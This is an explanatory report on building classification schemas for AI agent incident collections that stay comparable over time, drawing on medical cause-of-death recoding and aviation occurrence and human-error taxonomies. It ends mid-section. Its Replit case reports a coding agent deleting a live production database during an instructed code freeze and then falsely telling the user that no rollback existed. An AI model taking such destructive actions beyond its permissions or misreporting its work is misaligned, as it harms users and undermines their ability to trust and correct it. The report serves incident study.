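# Designing classification schemas for autonomous agent incidents that stay useful over time

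## What an incident record contains and why its categories age

An incident record is a structured account of a harmful failure that covers what happened, what caused it, who was harmed and how good the evidence is. Industries such as aviation and medicine have long kept these records to find patterns across many failures and prevent repeats. Researchers and international bodies now keep them for artificial intelligence too, including AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only producing text. A collection's schema lists the fields in each record and the values each field may take. It limits what anyone can later learn from the collection, and it has to keep working as the technology changes.

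### The Replit deletion as a record

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data, during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, which reports that the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion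 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, announced that the platform would keep development and production databases separate.

Six fields hold most of this.

| Field | Value | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Ran destructive commands without approval, inside a task a person had set | Lemkin's posts |
| Failure locus | Model, platform design, or both | Accounts differ |
| Adversary presence | No | Lemkin and Masad both trace the deletion to the agent |
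| Blast radius | One customer's live database | No account mentions other customers |
| Realized harm | Yes: data lost for a time, work interrupted | Lemkin's posts; data later restored |
| Confidence | High that the deletion happened, low on why | Customer and company agree on the event only |

Failure locus is the hardest of the six to fill. A program labeled the AI Incident Database record with the AI as the cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the risk. SaaStr puts most weight on the fact that the development and production versions of the app shared a single database, which the agent could write to. The choice matters for preventing a repeat, because separate databases protect the live data however badly the model behaves. The user arguably also had some part in what followed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation at the time described a rollback that covered database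 changes, but Lemkin apparently believed the agent's statement that there was none.

Confidence about the cause is low because the claim that the agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty comes from the agent's own answers to Lemkin's questions, and the agent was wrong about the rollback.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for filling one or more fields. The machine-assigned labels on the Replit record, for example, come from a taxonomy built at MIT. A codebook contains the written rules that a human or machine coder uses to choose a value, including in boundary cases. Without a rule on whether restored data still counts as lost, two careful coders could reasonably fill in the harm field for Replit differently.

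The most widely borrowed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property, so the Replit deletion can qualify as an incident even though the data was recovered. If an approval step had blocked the command, the event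 would have been a hazard.

Definitions of an incident differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, according to the comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), while legal definitions of a reportable incident tend to be narrower. A blocked deletion would therefore count as an incident in one collection but not in another.

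Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools three public collections, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and includes later lawsuits, fines and recalls in it. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, it keeps them separate because wrongly merging them would erase an incident, while failing to merge them would leave a duplicate. This is a sensible choice, though the resulting duplicates raise the total.

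### Facts, derived categories and missing values

It is a recorded fact that the agent deleted the database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also labels the agent "semi-autonomous", which is a category. A coder assigns it by applying a rule to facts, in this case that a person had delegated the task but nobody approved each command. If the registry stores those facts and states the rule, anyone can recompute this derived category when the rule changes. If it stores only the label, somebody has to go back to the sources to reclassify the incident.

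Recomputing a category works only if someone recorded the facts it depends on. Suppose a later schema splits "semi-autonomous" by whether a person was watching at the time. Few coders in 2025 would have had a field for that, though The Register's coverage of the Replit incident gives a clue, quoting a post in which Lemkin wonders whether the deletion happened between two sessions.

Keeping facts separate from labels also limits the damage from errors. The OECD runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news reports and classifies them with language models. One entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025), justifies the label "incident" partly by "permanent data loss", but the loss was not permanent. The entry is dated 19 July, the day Lemkin reported the successful rollback, and according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents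 and Hazards Monitor*, the pipeline writes an event's summary and metadata when it adds the event. That may explain how the error got in and why it stayed. The label is probably still correct, because the disruption was enough harm to justify it, but a reader can work that out only by separating the false fact from the label it supports.

An incident record should show why a field is empty. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health data, has separate codes for "unknown", where a proper value exists but nobody has it, and "not applicable", where no proper value exists. Its standard answer set for simple questions is yes, no, unknown and not applicable. In the Replit record, adversary presence is "no", because the people involved traced the deletion to the agent, so the attacker's method is "not applicable". The financial cost to SaaStr is "unknown", because there may well have been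 one but the company's account gives no figure.

Coders who enter "no" whenever the sources don't mention something can distort a whole collection. In a hypothetical set of 100 records, the sources report an attacker in 20, rule one out in 30 and don't address the question in 50. Counting those 50 as "no" puts the share of records with an attacker at 20%, while leaving them out puts it at 40%. The evidence establishes only that the share is between 20% and 70%.

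### Whether two coders agree

A field is of little use if its value depends on who filled it in. The usual test is to have two people code the same records independently and to compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance. Suppose that two coders judge adversary presence in 100 records:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
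| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 records, so observed agreement, Po, is 0.85. Some of that would happen even if both were guessing. If coder A said "yes" at random 30% of the time and coder B 25% of the time, they would both say "yes" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases and both say "no" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Expected agreement by chance, Pe, is the sum, 0.60. Then

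κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common scale from Landis and Koch labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, notes that the bands are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a version that defines chance agreement as if each coder tossed a fair coin, which gives 0.70 for the same table.

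Rare categories lower kappa sharply. If each coder finds an attacker in only 10 of the 100 records, and only 2 of those records are the same, they still agree on 84 records. But chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa drops to 0.11. A schema with many narrow categories will have many rare ones. A high kappa also doesn't show that the coded values are correct. Two coders who both relied on the OECD's summary would agree, wrongly, that SaaStr's data was permanently lost.

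### Why a count is not a rate

Once records accumulate, people count them, and a rising count looks like a worsening technology. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things together:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure gets reported.

Exposure is the amount of use in which something could have gone wrong, such as the number of agent sessions. With invented figures:

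| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share of failures reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 40 |

Use and the reporting rate both doubled, so the count quadrupled even though the agents failed as often per session as before. If the failure rate had halved in the second year, that year would still have added 20 records, twice as many as the first.

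Mengesha and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. All conversations in which users sought such support rose about threefold, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60% to a third. These rough estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, and the paper's uncertainty model gives a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Even so, by these estimates the rise in database entries was a poor guide to total harm, and it occurred while the harmful share fell.

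For most kinds of AI harm, nobody publishes the exposure figure. Without it, a public collection of incidents can show what people reported and give a minimum for the true number of events, but it cannot show how often agents fail. If the chance that an event is reported stays constant, it cancels out of a comparison between two years, and much trend analysis relies on that assumption.

### How a schema ages

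Categories can go out of date as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in that taxonomy. A new kind of failure would first show up in those records, but the label gives readers no way to tell them apart.

A category's meaning can change even when nobody edits its definition. In July 2025 Fortune cited nearly seven hours of unattended coding by the model Claude Opus 4 as a sign of what agents could do. Someone classifying incidents who takes "highly autonomous" to mean more independent than usual will require more independence each year, as typical agents become more independent. The number of incidents in that category may then fall even as agents act alone more often. A test based on the event itself, such as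 whether a person approved the command, stays more consistent over time.

Reporting thresholds also change. A new legal duty, an easier submission form or more press interest changes which failures reach the collection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a comparison of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as design decisions. Any later change to either affects the totals. The OECD has been preparing to accept open submissions alongside the news reports that feed its monitor. When it does, its count will probably rise even if incidents are no more frequent.

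Revising outdated categories breaks the continuity of the data. The OECD classified events with older machine-learning techniques until November 2024. It has since used large language models and has begun re-annotating the earlier records with them. Until that work is complete, a chart that spans November 2024 combines results from two different methods. Besides re-annotation, maintainers can use dual coding, in which coders classify the same records under the old and new versions and measure the difference. A crosswalk, a table that maps old categories to new ones, takes less work, but it can split an old category only if the records contain the facts needed to distinguish the new ones. Maintainers therefore have to choose between keeping categories that fit new incidents less and less well and revising them, which makes older records harder to compare with new ones. Sidhu and colleagues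 list this among the open problems of AI incident governance.

Older fields faced the choice long enough ago that the results are now visible. Medicine has changed its classification of causes of death and measured the effect on the statistics. Aviation has spent decades sorting human error into categories that coders may or may not agree on. Cybersecurity has to deal with adversaries and with victims who have reasons to keep quiet. Driving automation has a formal scale of autonomy and measures exposure in miles driven, whereas agent incident collections have no comparable measure of exposure.

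## Medicine: recoding causes of death and replacing a patient-safety reporting system

Two changes to medical records suggest that when a classification of AI incidents changes, it would help to code some of the same incidents under both versions. In 1999 the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death. Its statisticians coded the same deaths under the old and new versions, so they could work out how much of a later rise or fall came from the change in coding. England replaced its national system for reporting patient-safety incidents between 2021 and 2024, but it has no set of incidents it can match across the two systems, so its officials can describe the break in their figures but can't correct for it.

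### Coding the same deaths twice

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of codes for diseases, injuries and causes of death. New revisions have appeared roughly every ten years since 1900 to keep up with medical knowledge. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and ICD-10 for deaths from 1999 onward. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000 in ICD-9, and some of the rules for choosing among them also changed.

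The main mortality statistics count one underlying cause per death, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to it. A doctor writes this chain on the death certificate, with the immediate cause on the top line and the original cause on the lowest, and lists other contributing conditions in a separate part. Coders normally accept the cause on the lowest line. If the chain is implausible or uninformative, they use WHO's rules to select a better one from the same certificate. Because coders derive the underlying cause from what the doctor wrote, they can apply a new rule to an old certificate.

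*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the US agency that compiles these figures, added ICD-10 codes to deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes. One program turned the terms on each death certificate into codes, and another applied the rules for selecting the underlying cause of death. The programs rejected about 20% of the 2.3 million records, which then had to be coded by hand. The preliminary results covered 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the total.

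For each cause, NCHS then calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

For septicemia (blood poisoning), the ratio was 21,258 / 17,791 = 1.19, so the new version assigned about 19% more deaths to it. A ratio of 1 means the total stayed the same. CDC's *Comparability ratio* lists the final ratios, which vary widely. The reasons in the table below come from Anderson and colleagues.

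| Cause of death | Final ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5812 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts, where ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis |
| Kidney disease (nephritis, nephrotic syndrome and nephrosis) | 1.2555 | End-stage renal disease moved into this group |
| Stroke and related diseases | 1.0502 | Deaths moved here from pneumonia |
| Cancer | 1.0093 | Gains and losses almost cancel out |
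| Suicide | 1.0022 | Very few deaths moved |
| Heart disease | 0.9852 | Coders now pass over "cardiac arrest" if the certificate gives a more specific cause |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6974 | Coders now treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions |

Recorded pneumonia deaths fell because ICD-10 applied a selection rule more widely, although pneumonia kept its place in the classification. Under both versions, if the selected condition is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, coders choose that other condition. ICD-10 extended the list of conditions that coders can treat as causing pneumonia. For example, many deaths of people who had a stroke and then pneumonia moved from pneumonia to stroke. Comparing only the category names in the two versions would not reveal this change.

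The revision also changed the ranking of leading causes of death, which politicians and journalists tend to quote. Alzheimer's disease was not among the top ten causes in 1996 under ICD-9, but it ranked eighth for the same year under ICD-10, and chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

### Correcting a trend by hand

The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, the last year of ICD-9. The preliminary figure for 1999, the first year of ICD-10, was 63,686. That looks like a fall of 30.7% in a single year. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary ratio, 0.6982, gives an estimate of what coders would have counted in 1998 under ICD-10:

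91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144.

The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is 0.7%, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the new rule. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Massachusetts Deaths 1999* describes the same effect at the state level. Pneumonia deaths seemed to drop and Alzheimer's deaths seemed to jump, but after correction both rose slightly.

Alzheimer's disease is harder to correct, because its ratio did not stay still. About 95% of the deaths it gained came from a single ICD-9 category, presenile dementia, where coders had put phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia". Doctors were using such phrases more often each year:

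| ICD-9 category | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 |
| Both, roughly the ICD-10 figure for Alzheimer's | 33,274 | 38,397 |
| Both, divided by Alzheimer's alone | 1.56 | 1.69 |

Applying the preliminary 1996 ratio of 1.5536 to the 1998 deaths gives about 35,300, some 3,100 fewer than the sum of the two categories. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. A ratio holds only while the mix of cases inside the category stays much the same, and this cause-of-death ratio became noticeably wrong within two years. The mix of AI agent incidents probably changes faster than that, so a collection that relied on ratios would need to remeasure them on recent records at each revision.

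### What dual coding costs and what it cannot repair

Dual coding takes a lot of work and money at this scale. Anderson and colleagues report that a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and coding specialists worked for more than seven years on the whole move to ICD-10, which included new software, training and manuals. The double-coded file had its own funding, and Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* names eight federal contributors, including the National Cancer Institute. Even so, the preliminary ratios came out in May 2001, more than two years after the first deaths they were needed for. A public collection of agent incidents is far smaller, so coding all of it twice may be feasible, although the ratios for its rarer categories would be based on only a few records.

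The final file contains 2,318,212 deaths, and 21,290 of them have no ICD-10 code. In some cases NCHS had lost the input files that held the wording of the certificates. In others a state had later corrected the cause of death, and NCHS had updated the ICD-9 code but not the input file. The gap is under 1% and probably did little damage, but it came from routine record-keeping. People who maintain AI incident records depend largely on news articles and social media posts, which can disappear or change. If they keep only the codes and a link, they may be able to recode very little.

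Some new categories have no counterpart in the old version. For instance, ICD-9 had no code comparable to ICD-10's "other specified chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". Without an old figure to divide by, analysts cannot calculate a ratio, so the trend has to begin with the new version. Coders can extend it backwards only by recoding older years, if the original certificates record the necessary detail.

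A ratio also compares only totals, so it can hide large numbers of deaths moving into and out of a category. Cancer has a ratio close to 1, yet it gained deaths from the pneumonia category and lost others to HIV and to tumours of uncertain behaviour. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used the double-coded file to compare the versions death by death. Depending on the cause, one version captured between 26% and 100% of the deaths that the other had placed in the same category. Such mismatches can bias a study if most deaths among people exposed to a risk were coded under one version and most deaths among unexposed people under the other. A comparison of older and newer AI agents would have the same problem if coders had used a different schema for each. CDC also warns against applying the national ratios to groups defined by age, race or sex,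 because their mix of causes of death may differ from the national one.

Finally, the ratio reflects every difference between the two rounds of coding, including local conventions and software faults. ICD-10 at first required a certificate to state that a crash involved a "motor" vehicle, while ICD-9 coders had assumed so if the crash happened on a road. The preliminary ratio for motor vehicle deaths was 0.8527, and it rose to 0.9754 after US officials decided to keep the old assumption for roads and highways. Bacterial sepsis in newborns appeared to fall by nearly 9%, mainly because of errors in the new software, and Anderson and colleagues expected the figure to rise once programmers had fixed the errors. If an AI incident collection recodes its records with a new language model, the results will likewise reflect the change of model as well as the change of categories, unless the new model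 is also run on the old categories.

### ICD-11 and the next break

ICD-11 lets coders combine several codes, a method called postcoordination, instead of looking for one ready-made code that covers everything. For harm caused by medical care, they can link the injury, its source and how the source caused it. If a patient bled after an overdose of a blood thinner, one code would describe the bleeding, another the drug and another the overdose. Because these facts stay separate, analysts can group them differently later. But coders may also find it harder to agree, because two who choose the same main code can still attach different additional ones.

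WHO's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020) expected full use of ICD-11 from 2022, with countries already preparing. WHO provides a crosswalk that maps ICD-10 codes to ICD-11 codes, but it can't be used to predict how many deaths will be counted under each new code. That depends on what doctors in a given country write on death certificates and on the rules for selecting the underlying cause. Since at least the fifth revision, which it adopted in 1939, the United States has measured the effect of each change by coding the same deaths under both versions. A country that wants to compare causes of death before and after its move to ICD-11 needs a similar study of its own certificates.

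### England's new reporting system

Hospitals in England reported patient-safety incidents to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) until June 2024. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), opened in July 2021, and the last NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, moved to it in July 2024. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* defines an LFPSE incident as something unexpected or unintended that "could have or did lead to patient harm", which includes near misses.

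NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) describes the differences between the two systems.

| | NRLS | LFPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Manual upload, for most of the period a median of 18 to 32 days after the incident | Live, since late 2022 a median of 0 days after it |
| Who records | Mainly hospitals and other secondary care | Staff of any provider, patients and the public |
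| Event types | Incidents | Incidents, outcomes of concern, risks and good care |
| Organisation | Assumes that the incident happened where the report came from | Separates the place of the incident from the source of the report |
| Patients | One degree of harm per incident | Several patients per incident, each with a degree of harm |
| Type of harm | One grade for physical and psychological harm together | A separate grade for each |

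The scale of physical harm still has five grades, with "death" renamed "fatal". NHS England clarified the definitions, especially the boundaries between low, moderate and severe harm. It has little confidence so far in the new grades for psychological harm and left them out of its report.

The report compares the monthly averages from January 2021 to September 2023, when NRLS received most of the records, with those from July to December 2024, when LFPSE received almost all of them.

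| Physical harm | NRLS, per month | LFPSE, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Recorded deaths more than doubled. NHS England considers it unlikely that actual harm rose this much, because reporting is mostly voluntary and grading is partly subjective. It suggests several other explanations. Under NRLS, organisations checked the harm grade before the data became available, whereas LFPSE records appear immediately and staff can revise them later. Users may code less accurately while they are new to the system, and may have given less priority to reporting minor incidents. The mix of reporting organisations has also changed. NHS England doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed, and could not do so from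 the data.

NCHS coded the same deaths twice, so only the coding could differ. The English averages come from different incidents in different years, partly from different reporters, so dividing 1,273 by 558 to get 2.28 does not give a comparability ratio. A real change in harm would affect the result as much as a change in grading, and multiplying the old figures by 2.28 would assume that harm had not changed.

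NRLS and LFPSE ran side by side for three years, which could have provided the missing comparison. Most organisations seem to have kept submitting to NRLS after they moved to LFPSE. But the records are mainly free text with no link between the two datasets, and NHS England has not yet established how often both received the same incident. The two systems together received 288,405 records in June 2024, and LFPSE alone received 263,055 in July, after NRLS closed, so some of the June incidents may have been recorded twice. A shared identifier, or a few thousand incidents that staff deliberately entered and graded in both systems, would have been enough to estimate the effect of the new grading.

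Only 13 NRLS incidents in the period had no recorded degree of harm, compared with 241,162 in LFPSE, about 8% of its records. In nearly all of the LFPSE incidents without a grade, the number of patients affected was "unknown". NHS England's early analysis suggests that most involved no patient, so their degree of harm would be not applicable rather than unknown. In the second half of 2024, roughly 18,000 incidents a month had no grade. Counting them as "no harm" would raise the no-harm share in LFPSE from 64% to 67%, closer to the 71% in NRLS.

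NHS England says that neither system can provide the definitive number of safety events, and that the yearly growth in records must not be taken to mean that care is becoming less safe. The growth probably reflects more willingness to report and easier ways to do so. In studies cited by WHO's 2020 report, reporting systems caught between 7% and 15% of adverse events. The replacement also interrupted publication, with NHS England issuing its last official statistics from NRLS in October 2022 and resuming in April 2025. Its figures for early 2026 were still labelled "official statistics in development".

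### From a full classification to a minimal model

WHO had meanwhile tried to give countries a common way to classify such incidents. An expert group worked for three years on an International Classification for Patient Safety, surveyed specialists in two rounds and tested the terms in several languages. WHO's resulting *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) defines 48 concepts and sets out ten broad classes, such as incident type, patient outcomes, contributing factors and actions taken to reduce risk. Each class has further levels beneath it. WHO described the framework in that document as "not yet a complete classification" and never completed it as a separate product, though its concepts later shaped the patient-safety part of ICD-11.

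One of its own examples suggests why the task was hard. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, gets up at night and falls. If the patient is unhurt, the incident type is "patient accident – fall". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the type would probably be "clinical management", with the fall as a contributing factor. Because the classification depends on the outcome, anyone counting falls by incident type would miss many of the most serious ones. Researchers at AIHI, an Australian health research institute, ran into related problems when they adapted the framework to study deaths after medical complications. Some items had no definition, and the categories overlapped and did not cover every case.

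WHO's 2020 report gives three reasons for the framework's limited use: many reporting systems already existed by 2009, the framework served wider purposes than incident reporting, and few people knew about it. In 2011 WHO began work on the much smaller Minimal Information Model for Patient Safety. WHO's *Minimal Information Model User Guide* (2016) explains that reporting systems were collecting so much data that people struggled to extract practical lessons from it, while many countries did not collect data nationally. Countries can map an existing system to the model instead of building a new one.

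The basic version has eight categories:

- the patient's age and sex
- when the incident happened
- where it happened
- what was involved, and whether it was a suspected cause, a contributing factor or a mitigating factor
- the type of incident
- its outcome
- the action that followed
- the role of the person reporting

There is also a space for free text. An advanced version, for countries with a working system, has ten categories because it treats causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors separately.

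WHO tested the model against countries' existing reports. In Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan, the detailed content varied greatly, but the broader categories were more consistent. A later test with the European Union covered 407 reports in 25 formats from ten countries, seven of which already collected everything in the model. These tests checked whether the reports contained this information and did not measure agreement between coders.

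American death statistics also suggest that broad categories are easier to keep stable. In the preliminary ratios, chronic lower respiratory diseases as a group gained about 5% under ICD-10, while chronic and unspecified bronchitis, one part of the group, lost about 60%. Most of the movement was within the group, because new rules for combining terms moved deaths from one subcategory to another. A full taxonomy has many such internal boundaries, and a revision can shift any of them. Breadth doesn't guarantee stability, though. Influenza and pneumonia, also a broad group, lost 30% because the rule separating it from other causes of death changed.

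A small core lasts mainly because most of its fields record facts. The date and place of an incident don't depend on a theory of why it happened, so a new theory is no reason to recode them. Free text preserves some of the detail that the core leaves out, so later coders can return to it with new categories. Fields that record causes are less durable. According to WHO's 2020 report, the categories dealing with causation need more work, and the learning component of the European reporting systems was of very limited use. A maintainer can't simply drop the causal fields, because they matter most for preventing a repeat. It is safer to keep them in a separate part of the schema, with a version number on every value, and to expect to replace them.

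## Aviation: occurrence categories and the classification of human error

Aviation uses separate schemes to classify what happened in an accident and why it happened. Investigators may know within days that a crew flew a working aircraft into a hill and still disagree a year later about why. The categories for what happened have been extended to new kinds of aircraft with small edits. The categories for human error are harder to apply, and coders agree less as those categories get more specific.

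### What happened: the occurrence categories

In 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US group of officials and industry leaders, set up a joint team to write common definitions. One reason, according to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, was that existing taxonomies often did not cover hazards from new technologies and aircraft. The team's list, *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), has 36 categories, such as "bird", "fuel related" and "runway excursion". An occurrence is either an accident or an incident, which in aviation generally differ only in how badly people were hurt or the aircraft was damaged. Each category has a short code, a definition and usage notes, which serve as a codebook.

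ICAO collects data from national authorities through its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system, ADREP. The occurrence category is one field in the ADREP taxonomy, and ICAO keeps separate lists for the events in an occurrence, the phase of flight, the injuries, the damage, and the "descriptive" and "explanatory" factors. The occurrence category is mandatory in the European Union, according to *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (NoA DQT WG, 2022), a working group's manual for reporters and authorities.

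One occurrence can have several categories. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control, coders enter both "component failure (powerplant)" and "loss of control in flight". CAST/ICAO does this because prevention requires investigators to record every pertinent element. The category totals therefore add up to more than the number of occurrences.

The usage notes settle cases in which two coders might reasonably choose differently:

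| Situation | Coding |
|---|---|
| A part fails and makes the aircraft uncontrollable | Component failure only |
| A part fails, the aircraft stays controllable, but the crew then loses control | Component failure and loss of control |
| A crew in poor visibility flies a controllable aircraft into a hill | Controlled flight into terrain |
| A pilot crashes on purpose | Security related |
| A mechanical fault cuts off the fuel | Component failure, not fuel related |
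| The aircraft is missing | Unknown |
| The facts are clear but no category fits | Other |

These rules make coding more consistent, but they affect what a total means. Anyone who counts only "loss of control" will miss the flights on which a broken part made control impossible. The last two rows separate records that lack information from records that the list doesn't cover. Maintainers can use only the second group to tell that they need a new category.

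The order of events goes into a separate ADREP list. *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024), from Poland's aviation authority, ULC, tells coders who record a rejected take-off to record its trigger as well, because an earlier event caused the rejection. According to ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments*, an international group with members from governments, industry bodies and aircraft manufacturers reviews how states have classified occurrences involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kg, so consistency doesn't depend only on individual coders.

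### How the categories change

In October 2008, the joint CAST/ICAO team moved bird strikes from "other" into their own category and suggested that users recode bird strikes in their old "other" records. In October 2013, the team created a "medical" category and moved passengers' illnesses into it from "cabin safety events". Any chart of cabin events will show a drop at that date. The team warns of the change in the usage notes for both categories but doesn't estimate its size.

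In December 2017, the team extended the usage notes for the "fuel related" category to cover exhausted batteries in electrically propelled aircraft, including unmanned ones. The category already covered engines that lose power because the fuel has run out, among other causes, and a flat battery has the same effect. The revision log gives no reason for this change, as with most others, but the reason is clear enough from the wording. The team had treated drones similarly in 2011, when it placed deviations after a lost data link under "loss of control in flight", unless a component failure had directly caused the loss of the link.

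Extending an old category continues its time series but combines different kinds of event in one total. ADREP records propulsion type in a separate field, so an analyst can still separate flat batteries from empty tanks. A schema for AI agents could handle a new kind of tool the same way, by placing its failures in an existing category and recording the tool type in its own field.

ICAO did explain a change to the occurrence class, a related field that separates accidents, serious incidents and other incidents. It added a flow chart to Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigation, because states had struggled to tell serious incidents from other occurrences.

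Adding categories has a drawback, since each one creates another boundary. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explains in *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves the quality of the recorded data. The bureau includes a category only if reports of it are common or if it is rare but important. Applied to agent incidents, that rule would keep rare but severe failures out of "other" without creating a category for every unusual event.

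The categories also guide prevention. ICAO's *Standardized Framework for the Identification of National High-Risk Categories of Occurrences* (2024) suggests that states choose their safety priorities partly by finding which categories account for the most deaths. Those counts show a regulator which kinds of accident to focus on, but they don't explain why the accidents happen, such as why crews keep flying into terrain.

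### Why it happened: four levels of human error

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a widely used scheme for classifying the human causes of accidents. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based it on James Reason's model of organisational accidents, which traces an accident from the person at the controls back to the decisions of managers. The standard version has 19 categories on four levels.

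| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations |
| Preconditions | Physical and technological environment; adverse mental and physiological states; physical or mental limitations; communication, coordination and planning; fitness for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
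| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

A skill-based error is a slip in something a person does almost automatically, while a decision error is a deliberate plan that turns out to be wrong. Managers tolerate routine violations but not exceptional ones.

In 2005 the US Department of Defense adopted its own version, which changes some categories and divides them into 147 detailed codes. O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, tested it on two Navy accidents. Two human-factors experts coded each accident together, and then naval aviators training as safety officers coded one accident each. The table shows some of the 26 codes the experts chose for a helicopter accident, with the share of the 65 aviators who also chose each one.

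| Level | Experts' code | Aviators who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Violation through lack of discipline | 81.3% |
| | Poor risk assessment during the operation | 68.8% |
| | Procedural error | 18.8% |
| Preconditions | Overconfidence | 85.9% |
| | Complacency | 79.6% |
| | Fatigue | 32.8% |
| | Poor communication of critical information | 17.2% |
| Supervision | Inadequate leadership oversight | 89.1% |
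| | Lack of feedback from supervisors | 29.7% |
| Organisation | Organisational values or culture | 67.2% |

The Navy's confidentiality rules prevented publication of the accident's details, but the codes show roughly what happened. An overconfident crew misjudged a risk and broke the rules, its leaders supervised it poorly, and the organisation's culture contributed. A record limited to the first level would cover only what the crew did. Recording the other three levels helps identify changes that would also affect crews who had not yet had an accident.

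Most of the aviators saw this outline too, but they missed much of the detail. They agreed with the experts significantly more often than chance on 9 of the 26 codes and significantly less often on another 9. On the remaining 8 their answers did not differ significantly from chance. For the second accident, which involved a fixed-wing aircraft, they agreed with the experts on 6 of 21 codes.

### Whether coders agree on causes

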